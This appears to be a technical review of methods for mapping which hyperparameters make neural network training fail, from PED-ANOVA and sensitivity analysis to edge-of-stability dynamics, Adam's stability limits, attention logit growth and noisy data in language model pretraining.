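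A team can also fit a surrogate model to its first runs and place each new run where the surrogate's prediction is least certain, usually near the boundary. Gaussian process surrogates are the most common choice, according to *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023). This method can take very few runs if the boundary is smooth and the surrogate is accurate. Because runs chosen this way are not a random sample, the analyst has to calculate $D$ and the failure rate from the surrogate's predictions instead of directly from the runs.

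These methods were developed for computer models that give the same output every time they are run on the same input. Demange-Chryst and colleagues, for example, tested theirs on models of a loaded beam and a spreading fire. A training run's outcome can depend on its seed as well as its settings. In subset simulation, a chain could therefore settle on a setting that came close to failing only because of an unlucky seed. Retraining the 20 chosen settings with new seeds would reveal such cases but add 20 runs per threshold.

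Stopping runs early is simpler, and hyperparameter searches do it routinely. It is safe to stop a run that has already diverged, and this saves most of its compute, while stopping runs that still look healthy saves more but biases the labels. Suppose 5% of runs diverge, and 70% of those do so in the first tenth of training. The compute for 200 full runs would cover 2,000 runs of one tenth the length, which would catch about 70 failures instead of 10. It would also label about 30 runs healthy that would have diverged later. If late failures have different causes, the map will miss those causes, so the team should train a random sample of the surviving runs to the end.

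### New settings or repeated seeds

When the outcome depends partly on the seed, a team must decide whether to spend its next run on a new setting or on another seed at an old one. For a map, a new setting is almost always better. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{set}}$ be the variance in failure probability between settings, and $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ the average variance of the label between seeds at the same setting. If the team divides $n$ runs among random settings with $r$ seeds each, the estimated overall failure rate has a variance of

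$$\frac{r\,\sigma^2_{\text{set}} + \sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n},$$

which is smallest when $r = 1$. Suppose settings account for 60% of the label's variance. Then 40 settings with five seeds each, 200 runs in all, give an estimate only as precise as 59 runs at separate settings.

Repeating a setting with different seeds is worthwhile when the team cares about that one setting, such as the one it plans to use for an expensive run. Even then, 20 seeds give only a rough estimate of the failure probability. If none fail, the probability could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If 10 fail, the estimate is 50% with a standard error of 11 percentage points.

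Repeating a few runs with a second seed also helps estimate how much of the variance in outcomes a map could explain. If the team repeats a random selection of settings, the share of pairs with different outcomes is, on average, twice $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$. With an overall failure rate of 12%, the variance of the failure label is 0.106. If outcomes differ in 8% of pairs, the seed accounts for 0.04 of that variance, or 38%, and no map based on the settings alone can explain more than the remaining 62%. The rest of the repeats should go to settings near the estimated boundary that the team might use, because the outcome depends most on the seed where the failure probability is close to one half.

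## What have region-based methods shown about neural network hyperparameters?

Researchers have applied these methods to neural network hyperparameters mostly to learn what the best runs have in common. In an early direct application, *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning*, Paul Novello and colleagues used the kernel measure HSIC to compare each hyperparameter's distribution in the whole sample with its distribution among the 10% of networks with the lowest error.

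### Ten thousand small networks

In their main example, Novello and colleagues tested how well networks could learn the curve $1/(1+15x^2)$, a traditional test in approximation theory, from 11 points. They drew 10,000 random configurations of 14 hyperparameters, trained a network with each, and measured its error on 1,000 other points. The optimiser had by far the highest score, followed by the activation function (the nonlinear function applied to each unit's output), the loss function and the number of layers. The other ten scores were smaller than their estimation error, so their order could be noise.

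Individually, layer width ranked 13th out of 14 hyperparameters and batch size ranked fifth, but the two scored highly as a pair, which suggests that they interact. Any pair that includes the optimiser also scores highly, regardless of the other hyperparameter's effect. Finding the interaction between layer width and batch size therefore required leaving out the top four hyperparameters and comparing the remaining pairs.

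Repeating the analysis with 1,000 runs on each of three harder problems changed the rankings. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the leading settings were activation function, optimiser, batch size and loss function. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the leading settings included the learning rate and two settings specific to image networks. A ranking from one task is therefore a poor guide to the ranking for another.

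One way to test such a ranking is to fix the low-scoring settings and see whether accuracy falls. Novello and colleagues fixed them at values that reduce the computation needed to run a network, and tuned the important settings first. On MNIST, the resulting network matched the 98.4% accuracy of one found by an ordinary search, with about 68 times fewer weights. On CIFAR-10, keeping the fixed values lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

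### Putting settings on one scale

HSIC depends on the distances between an input's values, so the scores for a learning rate and a number of layers are hard to compare. In one toy example, two inputs range from 0 to 2, and a run hits the target if both are at most 1. The inputs matter equally, but their scores differ if the analyst samples one uniformly and the other from a narrow normal distribution around 1.

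Novello and colleagues replace each value $x_i$ with $u_i = \Phi_i(x_i)$, where $\Phi_i$ is the cumulative distribution function of the distribution the analyst sampled $x_i$ from. Every input is then uniform between 0 and 1, and the two toy inputs get the same score. For a categorical input, each category gets an interval whose length equals its probability. With three equally likely optimisers, a run with the first gets a random number between 0 and 1/3, a run with the second gets one between 1/3 and 2/3, and a run with the third gets one between 2/3 and 1.

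The Smirnov statistic does not need this step because it uses only the order of the values. For categorical hyperparameters, a Gaussian kernel on this scale gives a score that depends on the order in which the analyst lists the categories. The matching kernel avoids this problem.

### PED-ANOVA

Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter (2023), in *PED-ANOVA*, went back to dividing up variance. The usual method, f-ANOVA, fits a random forest to the results and divides the variance of the predicted performance among the hyperparameters. PED-ANOVA divides the variance of a label instead. (PED stands for Pearson divergence, another name for the chi-square divergence.)

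The analyst chooses two groups, the best share $\gamma$ of all runs and a smaller share $\gamma'$ within it. The label is 1 for runs in the smaller group. The theorem gives the variance due to hyperparameter $d$ alone as

$$v_d = \left(\frac{\gamma'}{\gamma}\right)^2 \chi^2\!\left(p_d^{\gamma'} \,\|\, p_d^{\gamma}\right),$$

where $p_d^{\gamma'}$ and $p_d^{\gamma}$ are the densities of the hyperparameter in the two groups. If $\gamma = 1$, the larger group is the whole sample, and $v_d$ is the numerator of the label's first-order Sobol' index. A smaller $\gamma$ shows what separates excellent runs from good ones.

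The algorithm has four steps:

1. Sort the runs from best to worst and mark the two groups.
2. For each hyperparameter, smooth its values in each group into a density curve.
3. Compute the divergence between the two curves and multiply it by $(\gamma'/\gamma)^2$.
4. Divide each result by the sum of all of them, so that they add up to 100%.

Watanabe and colleagues processed 100 million data points in under a minute, but estimated that f-ANOVA would need more than a week for 100,000 points. A team with 500 training runs will not notice much difference in speed.

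The last step, which scales the importances to sum to 100%, can mislead. In the Ishigami failure problem, PED-ANOVA would give the three inputs 23%, 10% and 67%, although their first-order indices add up to only 0.10. Watanabe and colleagues list as a limitation that the total variance is hard to obtain with many hyperparameters. For a pass/fail label, the total variance is $\kappa(1-\kappa)$ with $\kappa = \gamma'/\gamma$, so an analyst can divide by that instead.

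The PED-ANOVA paper tests the method on a weighted sum of four squared inputs, each between −5 and 5. When an input has an absolute value of at least 1, the weights are 1, 1/5, 1/25 and 1/125, so the order of importance is $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$. Closer to 0, the weights are rearranged and the order becomes $x_2, x_3, x_4, x_1$. PED-ANOVA recovered the original order for the whole space. For the step from the best 10% to the best 1%, it ranked $x_2$ and $x_3$ highest and showed that $x_1$ mattered less. The best 10% already covered a narrower range of $x_2$, which lowered its score relative to $x_3$.

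### What separates good image classifiers

Watanabe and colleagues then analysed JAHS-Bench-201, a benchmark that predicts the accuracy of image classifiers from their settings. They queried it for 41 million combinations of 12 hyperparameters. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results as percentages of the total importance.

| Hyperparameter | f-ANOVA, raw accuracy | PED-ANOVA, best 10% | PED-ANOVA, best 1% | PED-ANOVA, from best 10% to best 1% |
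|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network width | 1.6 | 60.2 | 35.3 | 9.1 |
| TrivialAugment | 0.0 | 4.3 | 13.2 | 28.3 |
| Third layer operation | 64.7 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Learning rate | 1.4 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 4.1 |

To reach the best 10%, a network mostly needs to be wide. Nearly all networks in that group are already wide, so width matters little for getting from there to the best 1%. TrivialAugment, which randomly alters the training images, is the most useful setting for that last step, even though its f-ANOVA score could lead an engineer to drop it.

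f-ANOVA gives 65% to the third operation, which is the type of layer at one position in the network. Watanabe and colleagues call this a misclassification, because all the options are about equally common among the best 1%. For someone studying failures, it is a lead. They explain that most of the variance in accuracy lies at the poor end of the range, so a bad choice of operation may well be what separates useless networks from ordinary ones. Ranking the settings for the worst 10% would test this, though only on predicted accuracies, which leave out any effect of the seed.

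### Settings that exist only sometimes

The dropout rate, the share of units that training randomly disables at each step, applies only to runs that use dropout. Giving the other runs a dummy value lowers its importance score. Novello and colleagues built an example in which one input, whenever it is used, is as important as another. When only a tenth of the runs used the first input, its score was so low that an analyst would be tempted to discard it.

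Their solution is to rank the dropout rate only within the runs that use dropout, alongside all the other settings in those runs. This leaves fewer runs to analyse. If half the runs use dropout and half, independently, use momentum, only a quarter use both. They decided not to analyse such combinations.

PED-ANOVA assumes that every hyperparameter is present in every run. An obvious repair is to count "absent" as one more value. But Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe (2026), in *Conditional PED-ANOVA*, prove that this passes the importance of the switch on to the settings it controls. If the switch affects the outcome only by deciding which settings are in use, then

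$$v_{\text{setting}} = v_{\text{within}} + v_{\text{switch}}.$$

A LoRA rank, for example, would get credit for the choice of LoRA over training all the weights.

Baba and colleagues keep only $v_{\text{within}}$. For a setting that is either present or absent, they compute how much the probability of hitting the target varies with the setting's value among the runs that have it, then multiply that variance by the share of runs that have it.

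One of their test problems has a switch $c$ that is on or off equally often. If it is off, the loss is $x$, which lies between −5 and −2. If it is on, the loss is $y$, which lies between 2 and 5. The best 10% of runs therefore have the switch off and $x$ below −4.4. Among runs that use $x$, a fifth hit this target and $x$ determines which, so the variance in whether a run hits the target is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Only half of all runs use $x$, so 0.08 is attributed to $x$, 0.01 to the switch and 0 to $y$. The table shows the exact shares for three targets.

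| Target | Method | Switch $c$ | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 10% | "Absent" as a value | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| Best 10% | Conditional | 11% | 89% | 0% |
| Best 50% | "Absent" as a value | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Best 50% | Conditional | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best 90% | "Absent" as a value | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| Best 90% | Conditional | 11% | 0% | 89% |

The switch alone decides which runs are in the better half, and only the conditional version shows this.

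The evidence from real tasks is weaker. Baba and colleagues used a benchmark with six model types, including random forests and support vector machines, and correlated each type's best accuracy with the importance of its most important setting. The average correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the best adaptation of an older method. None of the six types was a neural network, and a more accurate model type does not necessarily have more important settings.

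### From the best runs to the worst

Swapping the pass and fail labels does not change these rankings. At any value of an input, the chance of passing is 1 minus the chance of failing, so both have the same variance. The last two rows of the table therefore give the ranking for the worst 10% as well as the best 90%. Rankings for the best and worst runs can differ because their thresholds are at opposite ends of the results. In the example, $x$ matters most for reaching the best 10% but is irrelevant to landing in the worst 10%.

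In the spreadsheet of 500 runs, whether the learning rate was above 0.003 explains 63% of the variance in which runs diverged. If the best 50 runs had high rates as often as healthy runs in general, the same input would explain only about 1% of the variance in which runs were among the best 50.

Novello and colleagues targeted the worst 10% of runs on CIFAR-10 and on the Bateman equations, a physics problem, because many of those runs had diverged. On CIFAR-10, the activation function was mainly responsible for the worst errors. Most of the worst networks used the sigmoid function and none of the best did, so they suggested removing it from the search. On the Bateman equations, they singled out two optimisers, Adagrad and RMSprop. This is factor mapping of failed training runs, although they don't call it that. By contrast, the work on hyperparameter importance that Baba and colleagues review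 aims to explain performance.

Defining failure as a fixed 10% of runs is still crude, and it is better to label the diverged runs directly. If 12% of runs diverge, the 10% group leaves out some of them based on the size of their errors. If only 3% diverge, most of the group is runs that learned badly but did not diverge.

Optuna, a library for hyperparameter search, can do this with its implementation of PED-ANOVA, which by default targets the best 10% of all runs. For the spreadsheet, where 12% of runs failed, the analyst would change the target to the best 88%. Optuna fits the method only to runs recorded as complete, so the analyst also has to record each diverged run as complete, with a loss higher than that of any healthy run.

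### When an optimiser chose the runs

Many old training logs come from Bayesian optimisation, which fits a surrogate model to finished runs and uses it to pick promising settings for the next ones. In *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) warn that this bias towards promising settings can distort plots of how each hyperparameter affects performance. They divide the hyperparameter space into sub-regions and look for those where the plots are reliable. The plots are likely to be among the least reliable in a failure region, because a successful search avoids it.

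Baba and colleagues reran the switch example with a common Bayesian method. The switch's importance now peaked when the target was about the best 90% of runs, instead of the best 50%. Importance peaks when the target group contains exactly the runs with the switch off, so about 90% of the runs must have had this good setting. That leaves roughly 100 runs in 1,000 for studying the bad setting, compared with 500 under random sampling.

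The search can also make a harmless setting look dangerous. Suppose a team starts with 100 random runs, half of them with dropout, and 12 diverge because of high learning rates. The optimiser then chooses 400 more runs with low learning rates and turns dropout off because that improves accuracy. Only 5 of these runs diverge. If dropout has no effect on divergence, about 6 of the 50 runs with dropout would diverge (12%), compared with 11 of the 450 without it (2.4%). Dropout looks five times as risky only because most of the runs without it also had low learning rates.

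Watanabe and colleagues recommend comparing the target group with all the runs the optimiser chose, rather than with an even spread over the search space. This corrects for the optimiser's preference for some values, but dropout would still appear linked to failure, because it was used in 35% of the failures and only 10% of all the runs. The team could compare runs with similar learning rates, or analyse only the random runs at the start of the search. Novello and colleagues began their Bayesian searches with 50 random runs, which would include only about six failures at a failure rate of 12%, so a separate random sample is usually necessary.

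Even a random sample of configurations can end up missing some runs. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the recorded networks should have been spread evenly over the range of depths, but they were not. Novello and colleagues suggest that some configurations ran out of memory, or trained so slowly that 1,000 others finished first. They still judged depth unimportant, because the best networks had about the same spread of depths as the recorded sample. That comparison cannot show whether depth affects failures, because any runs that ran out of memory were failures that left no record. A team can avoid the problem by logging each configuration before its run starts.

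## Why does training fail at thresholds?

A 1% change in the learning rate can decide whether a run converges or diverges, because training repeats the same small effect thousands of times. In the gradient-descent example, a run diverges if the learning rate times the curvature, $\eta\lambda$, exceeds 2. At $\eta\lambda = 1.99$, the weight shrinks by 1% per step and is about 23,000 times smaller after 1,000 steps. At 2.01, it grows by 1% per step and ends up about 21,000 times larger.

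Two things complicate this picture in real networks. Most optimisers have a different limit from 2, and the curvature changes as the network trains.

### How momentum and Adam change the limit

Momentum moves the weights along a running average $m$ of recent gradients. At each step $m$ becomes $\beta m + (1-\beta)g$, where $g$ is the new gradient and $\beta$ is usually about 0.9. The limit follows from a short calculation. Exactly at the limit, a weight on a parabola jumps back and forth between $w$ and $-w$, so each step covers a distance of $2w$ and the average must have size $2w/\eta$, with a sign that flips every time. Putting this into the update gives

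$$\frac{2w}{\eta} = -\beta\,\frac{2w}{\eta} + (1-\beta)\lambda w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ the limit is 19 times higher than without momentum, because gradients that keep reversing mostly cancel in the average.

Some software leaves out the factor $1-\beta$ in front of the gradient, which makes every step larger and lowers the limit again. Cohen and colleagues (2021) derived the limits without this factor, and *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) added the limits that include it. Nesterov momentum is a variant that gives the newest gradient extra weight.

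| Optimiser | Limit on the sharpness | Limit at $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $2/\eta$ | $2/\eta$ |
| Momentum without the factor $1-\beta$ | $(2+2\beta)/\eta$ | $3.8/\eta$ |
| Momentum with the factor | $(2+2\beta)/((1-\beta)\eta)$ | $38/\eta$ |
| Nesterov without the factor | $(2+2\beta)/((1+2\beta)\eta)$ | $1.36/\eta$ |
| Nesterov with the factor | $(2+2\beta)/((1-\beta)(1+2\beta)\eta)$ | $13.6/\eta$ |

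An analyst who pools runs from two codebases should check which convention each follows, because the same learning rate can be ten times closer to the limit in one than in the other.

Adam, a very common optimiser for language models, combines momentum with a second running average, $\nu$, which tracks the squared gradient of each weight. It divides each weight's step by $\sqrt{\nu}$, so weights with large gradients take smaller steps. When the momentum setting $\beta_1$ is 0.9, Adam's limit is also $38/\eta$, but it applies to the *preconditioned* sharpness, the largest curvature after the same rescaling. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the same formula and suggests that these higher limits may be why Adam is so robust.

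Strictly, the formula holds only if $\nu$ stays fixed, but Adam updates $\nu$ at every step. Cohen and colleagues (2022) therefore tested the formula by training a small network on CIFAR-10 with many values of the learning rate and of Adam's two averaging settings, using the whole dataset at each step. The preconditioned sharpness settled close to the predicted limit each time.

### The edge of stability

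That result puts ordinary successful runs right at the limit, which is odd if crossing it means failure. Cohen and colleagues had found the same thing for plain gradient descent. As long as the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, training tends to raise it. In one image network trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. At practical learning rates, the sharpness rises until it reaches the limit and then hovers there, a regime they named the edge of stability.

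In one of their runs the learning rate was 0.01, so the limit was 200. After the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, a little further each time. The loss kept falling until the swings were large enough to affect it, and it spiked about 215 steps after the sharpness crossed the limit. Then it continued to fall, unevenly. In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, and the sharpness immediately started rising towards the new limit of 300.

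Keeping $\eta\lambda$ below 2 throughout training is possible but slow. In one comparison it took 3,700 steps, compared with 1,000 at a larger learning rate. A team that labelled a run as failing whenever $\eta\lambda$ exceeded 2 would mislabel most of its good runs.

The sharpness can even stay above the limit of $2/\eta$ without training diverging. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) in which several curvatures sat 5% to 14% above $2/\eta$, but the curvature along the step that training took was equal to $2/\eta$. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, report a similar gap for Adam, which is widest when momentum is low. The largest curvature can overstate the danger because a sharply curved direction does little harm if the gradient hardly points along it.

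### Why some bursts of rising loss end

On a parabola the curvature is the same everywhere, so a weight that starts to overshoot never stops. A network can escape to a flatter place. Li, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a loss that has two weights:

$$f(x,y) = (50x+200)\,y^2 - x + 5, \qquad x > -4.$$

This is a valley along $y = 0$ that slopes down and narrows as $x$ increases, with a curvature across it of $100x+400$. Training moves down the valley until the curvature passes $2/\eta$, and then $y$ starts to swing with growing amplitude. The slope in the $x$ direction, $50y^2-1$, becomes positive once $|y|$ exceeds about 0.14, so large swings push $x$ back to where the valley is wider. There the swings die down and the loss falls again.

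In small networks, Li and colleagues also saw the loss rise while the sharpness was above $2/\eta$ and fall once it was below. Training diverges when it does not reach a flatter region in time. The analyst can therefore use the limit on $\eta\lambda$ to identify when a burst can start, but the burst's outcome depends on the shape of the loss further away, which the sharpness does not measure.

### Language models at the limit

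Language models train on small random batches, and then $2/\eta$ is no longer the right limit even for a quadratic loss, because the curvature varies from batch to batch. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, replaced it with a critical learning rate, the highest rate at which a quadratic approximation of training stays bounded. A run is at the edge of stability when its actual learning rate is close to the critical one. They estimate the critical rate at a saved checkpoint in four steps:

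1. Freeze Adam's rescaling and replace the loss on each batch with its quadratic approximation around the checkpoint.
2. Estimate the most negative curvature and add a penalty that cancels it. (A direction that curves downwards makes the approximation run away at any learning rate, although the real network trains normally.)
3. Simulate 25 or 50 steps on this approximation at several learning rates around the actual one, with the same batches each time.
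4. Divide the lowest rate at which the weights run away by the actual rate. A ratio between 0.9 and 1.1 counts as the edge.

They applied this to more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. Many checkpoints, but not all, were at the edge. They tried eight peak learning rates for the three larger model sizes, and at the three lowest rates, 54 of 90 checkpoints were at the edge.

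In runs of the 787-million-parameter model with peak learning rates of 0.0025 and above, the actual rate was clearly above the critical rate at 44 of 50 checkpoints. The best peak rate found for this model was 0.0025, even though at least four of that run's ten checkpoints must have been above the critical rate. At a peak of 0.04, the approximation diverged at every rate simulated, but the real network still completed training. Such high rates led to a worse final loss across the experiments, so training far above the critical rate can produce a bad model instead of diverging.

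The edge disappears when the learning rate becomes small enough. After a cut to 60% of a peak rate of 0.002, no later checkpoint was at the edge. The cut alone would have raised the ratio from about 1 to 1.67, but its median afterwards was 1.3. This suggests that the curvature rose after the cut, but not enough to return training to the edge. After smaller cuts, to 70% of the peak, training was back at the edge at 26 of 36 checkpoints when the peak rate was 0.008 and at none when it was 0.0005.

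The threshold also disappears at small batch sizes. With 512 or 1,024 sequences per batch, the smallest model stayed near the edge for most of training. With 256, it left early, and from step 3,600 on, no simulated learning rate made the weights diverge. Cai and colleagues also lowered the learning rate by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ each time they halved the batch size, so batch size may not explain the whole effect. It probably contributes through gradient noise. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) find that smaller batches lead training into wider, flatter basins, and their theory ties the noise to $\eta/B$, where $B$ is the batch size. Even with the lower learning rate, each halving of the batch raises $\eta/B$ by 41%.

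The edge also appeared at different batch sizes across the five text datasets tested, so a boundary drawn on one dataset may lie elsewhere on another.

### Why short warm-up causes early spikes

Zhou and colleagues measured the sharpness of language models from the first steps of training. Sharpness is very low at initialisation, jumps after the first update, and then drops steeply. A network therefore tolerates a high learning rate least in its first steps, and warm-up keeps the rate low until sharpness has dropped.

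To test training without that protection, they cut warm-up to 16 steps for models with 93 million and 170 million parameters. At peak learning rates from about 0.0005 to 0.008, every run stalled on a loss plateau around the end of warm-up, and higher rates produced higher spikes. This happened even though they clipped the gradients, scaling down any that exceeded a set size.

They conclude that a higher peak rate needs a proportionally longer warm-up. Their test supports this up to a peak rate of about 0.004, but doubling the rate again left the best warm-up length at 1,024 steps. The best length is the one with the lowest validation loss, so the rule describes good performance and need not match the point where training fails. The sharpness curves also show raw curvature, while their models trained with Adam, whose limit applies to the preconditioned curvature.

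Warm-up may also lower the sharpness itself. The limit of $38/\eta$ falls as the learning rate rises. In translation models with a warm-up of 40,000 steps, Cohen and colleagues (2022) saw the preconditioned sharpness rise until it was at or near the limit, then fall with it. But a long warm-up does not always prevent failure. One design, which normalises the signal after each layer instead of before it, failed late in warm-up, when its preconditioned sharpness and its loss both spiked.

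### Adam's lag

Adam can recover from instability in a way that plain gradient descent can't. When the weights start to swing, the gradients grow, $\nu$ grows with them, and the steps shrink until training is stable again. Cohen and colleagues saw this cycle repeat at a low learning rate. At a higher rate, Adam instead recovered by moving to a flatter region. They speculate that the outcome depends on how fast $\nu$ adapts compared with how fast the weights move.

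How quickly $\nu$ adapts depends on the setting $\beta_2$. Suppose the gradient of some weight has been 1 for a long time, then jumps to 10 and stays there. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, momentum reflects most of the jump within 20 steps, but with the common value $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $\nu$ takes thousands of steps to catch up. Meanwhile, the weight's updates grow to 5.2 times their normal size, and after 1,000 steps they are still 25% too large. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which Cai and colleagues used, the updates peak at only 1.1 times their normal size.

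The lag also causes an outsized step when a weight receives an ordinary gradient after a long time with almost none, because its $\nu$ is still close to 0. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first such step can be 3.2 times the normal size. Weights for rare words have almost no gradient for much of training. Cai and colleagues found that these weights can dominate the measured sharpness, so they used a small vocabulary and removed text containing rare tokens before measuring it.

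### When attention logits grow

Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The network multiplies the current token's vector by one weight matrix to get a query, and each earlier token's vector by another to get a key. The dot product of a query and a key is a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into shares that add up to 1. If every entry in both matrices doubles, the logits quadruple.

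When attention is split between two earlier tokens whose logits differ by 1, their shares are 73% and 27%. When the logits differ by 10, the shares are 99.995% and 0.005%, so attention is nearly one-hot. The gradient that reaches the logits is proportional to the product of the two shares, which is about 0.2 in the first case and 0.00005 in the second. Once attention has saturated this way, the matrices get almost no gradient to shrink them back.

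The gradient does not stay small everywhere, though. Write the gap as $s\,g$, where $s$ is the overall scale of the logits and $g$ measures how much better one token matches than the other. The first token's share is

$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-sg}}, \qquad \frac{da}{dg} = s\,a(1-a).$$

Near a tie, where $g$ is close to 0, the slope is $s/4$, and the largest curvature is about $0.1s^2$. If the logits grow tenfold, the slope near a tie grows tenfold and the curvature a hundredfold. A tiny change in the weights can then switch attention from one token to another. During training, the gradient is almost zero for long stretches and then suddenly becomes large, a pattern Adam handles worst because of its lag.

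A common remedy, query-key normalisation, keeps the logits from growing without limit by scaling queries and keys to a controlled length before multiplying them. Cai and colleagues used it in all their models, so their finding that networks can still train far above the critical learning rate may not hold for models without it.

### What an analyst can put on the map

These mechanisms suggest some combined inputs that the analyst can calculate from the settings before a run. For Adam, $\eta(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)$ puts runs with different momentum on one scale. Raising $\beta_1$ from 0.9 to 0.95 lifts the limit from $38/\eta$ to $78/\eta$, about as much as halving the learning rate would. Another candidate is the peak learning rate divided by the length of warm-up. Either input may separate failures better than the raw settings, as $\eta\lambda$ did in the gradient-descent example.

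Learning rate times sharpness is closer to the mechanism but harder to use. Nobody can set the sharpness before a run, because it develops during training and depends on the learning rate, warm-up and batch size. In the middle of training, many healthy runs sit near the limit, so the product hardly varies among them, and once a run is failing, the failure may have changed the sharpness. An early measurement multiplied by the planned peak learning rate is more promising, provided that it is taken after the first update and not at initialisation. The extra compute is modest. Cai and colleagues put the compute for one curvature calculation at about three times that for a gradient, so an estimate that needs 100 of them takes roughly as much compute as 300 training steps.

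If a short warm-up causes failure by exposing the network to high sharpness, warm-up length and measured sharpness contain much of the same information. Ranking them together may therefore understate the effect of warm-up. A team choosing settings should rank only the settings and use sharpness in an early-warning rule that stops runs likely to fail.

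## Which settings make language model pretraining diverge or spike?

Teams cannot afford to repeat a large pretraining run 20 times to see how often it fails, so most evidence about which settings destabilize training comes from small models that researchers deliberately pushed until training failed. Logs of large runs show how often training becomes unstable at full scale, but they usually cover only one run per model.

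### Large-model failures in small models

Teams scaling up transformers found that hyperparameters that worked on small models could fail on large ones. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced these failures in small models by raising the learning rate. They tested rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, and two problems known from very large models appeared at the high end. In one, the attention logits grow until attention becomes nearly one-hot. In the other, the output logits, which determine the probability of each possible next token, drift to very negative values late in training.

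Remedies used in large models also worked in small ones. With query-key normalisation, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. Without it, larger models diverged at lower learning rates, so the effect of learning rate depends on model size.

To compare models, Wortsman and colleagues averaged the gap between the final loss and the best loss over seven learning rates. They clipped any loss above its starting value to that value, which makes the score mostly a count of failures. Their vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens gives a starting loss of roughly 10.4. If the best loss is 3, one complete failure among the seven rates adds about 1.1 to the score, while a loss that is 0.1 too high at five rates adds only 0.07.

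Every run whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 had diverged, so they also fitted a curve of that logit against model size. From the curve, they predicted that the logit would exceed 10,000 in a model with 4.8 billion parameters trained at a learning rate of 0.01, and that the model would diverge. It did diverge when they trained it.

### Random tokens in the training data

Engineers often blame failed runs on bad data. Web text includes nearly random strings, such as hash codes. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, tested this explanation by adding random tokens to clean text. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters for up to 20,000 steps of about 260,000 tokens, with 20 seeds per setting.

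A run counted as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats per token above its lowest value so far for at least 600 steps. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and a rise of 0.5 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 40% less probability on average. Runs that spiked and recovered counted as stable.

None of the 220 runs on clean text diverged. These were 20 runs for each of 11 dense models of different shapes. Twenty runs are weak evidence about any one model, but all 220 together put the models' average failure probability on clean text below about 1.4%.

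Noise in the training data made a model with 540 million parameters diverge. No seed diverged when 30% of the tokens were noise, and all 20 did at 70%. At 55%, the model diverged more often as the set of possible random tokens shrank from the full vocabulary of 200,000 to five. Unpredictability alone cannot explain this, because random tokens are easier to predict when they come from a smaller set. The best possible loss is 1.6 nats for a random choice among five tokens and 12.2 for a choice among 200,000.

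The result also explains why a 2025 study by Ru and others, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found no spikes or divergence from random tokens. That study drew the tokens only from the full vocabulary, which is the safest part of the range.

Zhang and colleagues found little relationship between how common their five tokens were and how often training diverged. They compared sets ranging from very common tokens to ones that never occur in the clean text, and the correlation between frequency and divergence rate was 0.125. However, the comparison appears to cover only five sets, so the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Inserting random tokens between the clean ones caused more divergence than overwriting clean tokens with random ones.

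Larger models diverged more often at the same noise share, mainly because they were deeper. Widening a 10-layer model from 540 million to 3.4 billion parameters had a limited effect on stability, while going from 5 to 35 layers at a fixed width made training much less stable. With only 5% noise, the 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs.

That 15% is 3 of 20 seeds, compared with 0 of 20 on clean text. If noise made no difference and three of those 40 runs were going to fail anyway, all three would be in the noisy group about 12% of the time. This is weak evidence on its own, but more noise raised the divergence rate at every model size, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

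The small effect of width may depend on the experiments' use of maximal update parametrisation, which lowers the learning rate of the large weight matrices in proportion to a model's width. The experiments had no similar adjustment for depth. Wortsman and colleagues also found that sensitivity to the learning rate grew faster with depth than with width when they used query-key normalisation. Without it, attention logits caused more trouble as models grew in either width or depth.

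### Telling noisy data from a high learning rate

A team whose run diverges needs to know whether to clean the data or lower the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared runs on noisy text at a learning rate of 0.0185 with runs on clean text at learning rates from 0.0325 to 0.0525. They chose these settings so that both groups diverged about equally often. They recorded the largest attention logit at step 1,000, when the earliest divergence began.

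On clean text, settings became unstable, meaning that at least one of the 20 seeds diverged, when this logit exceeded about 4,000. Every seed that diverged was above that value, and some stable ones were too. On noisy text, the threshold was about 1,800, and the logits stayed below 4,000 even where every run diverged. The same two thresholds held in dense models with 540 million, 1.5 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and in a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks.

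If a run diverges with a largest logit between 1,800 and 4,000, noisy data is a more likely cause than a high learning rate. The size of the weights also helps distinguish the two, since the weights grew with higher learning rates but not with more noise.

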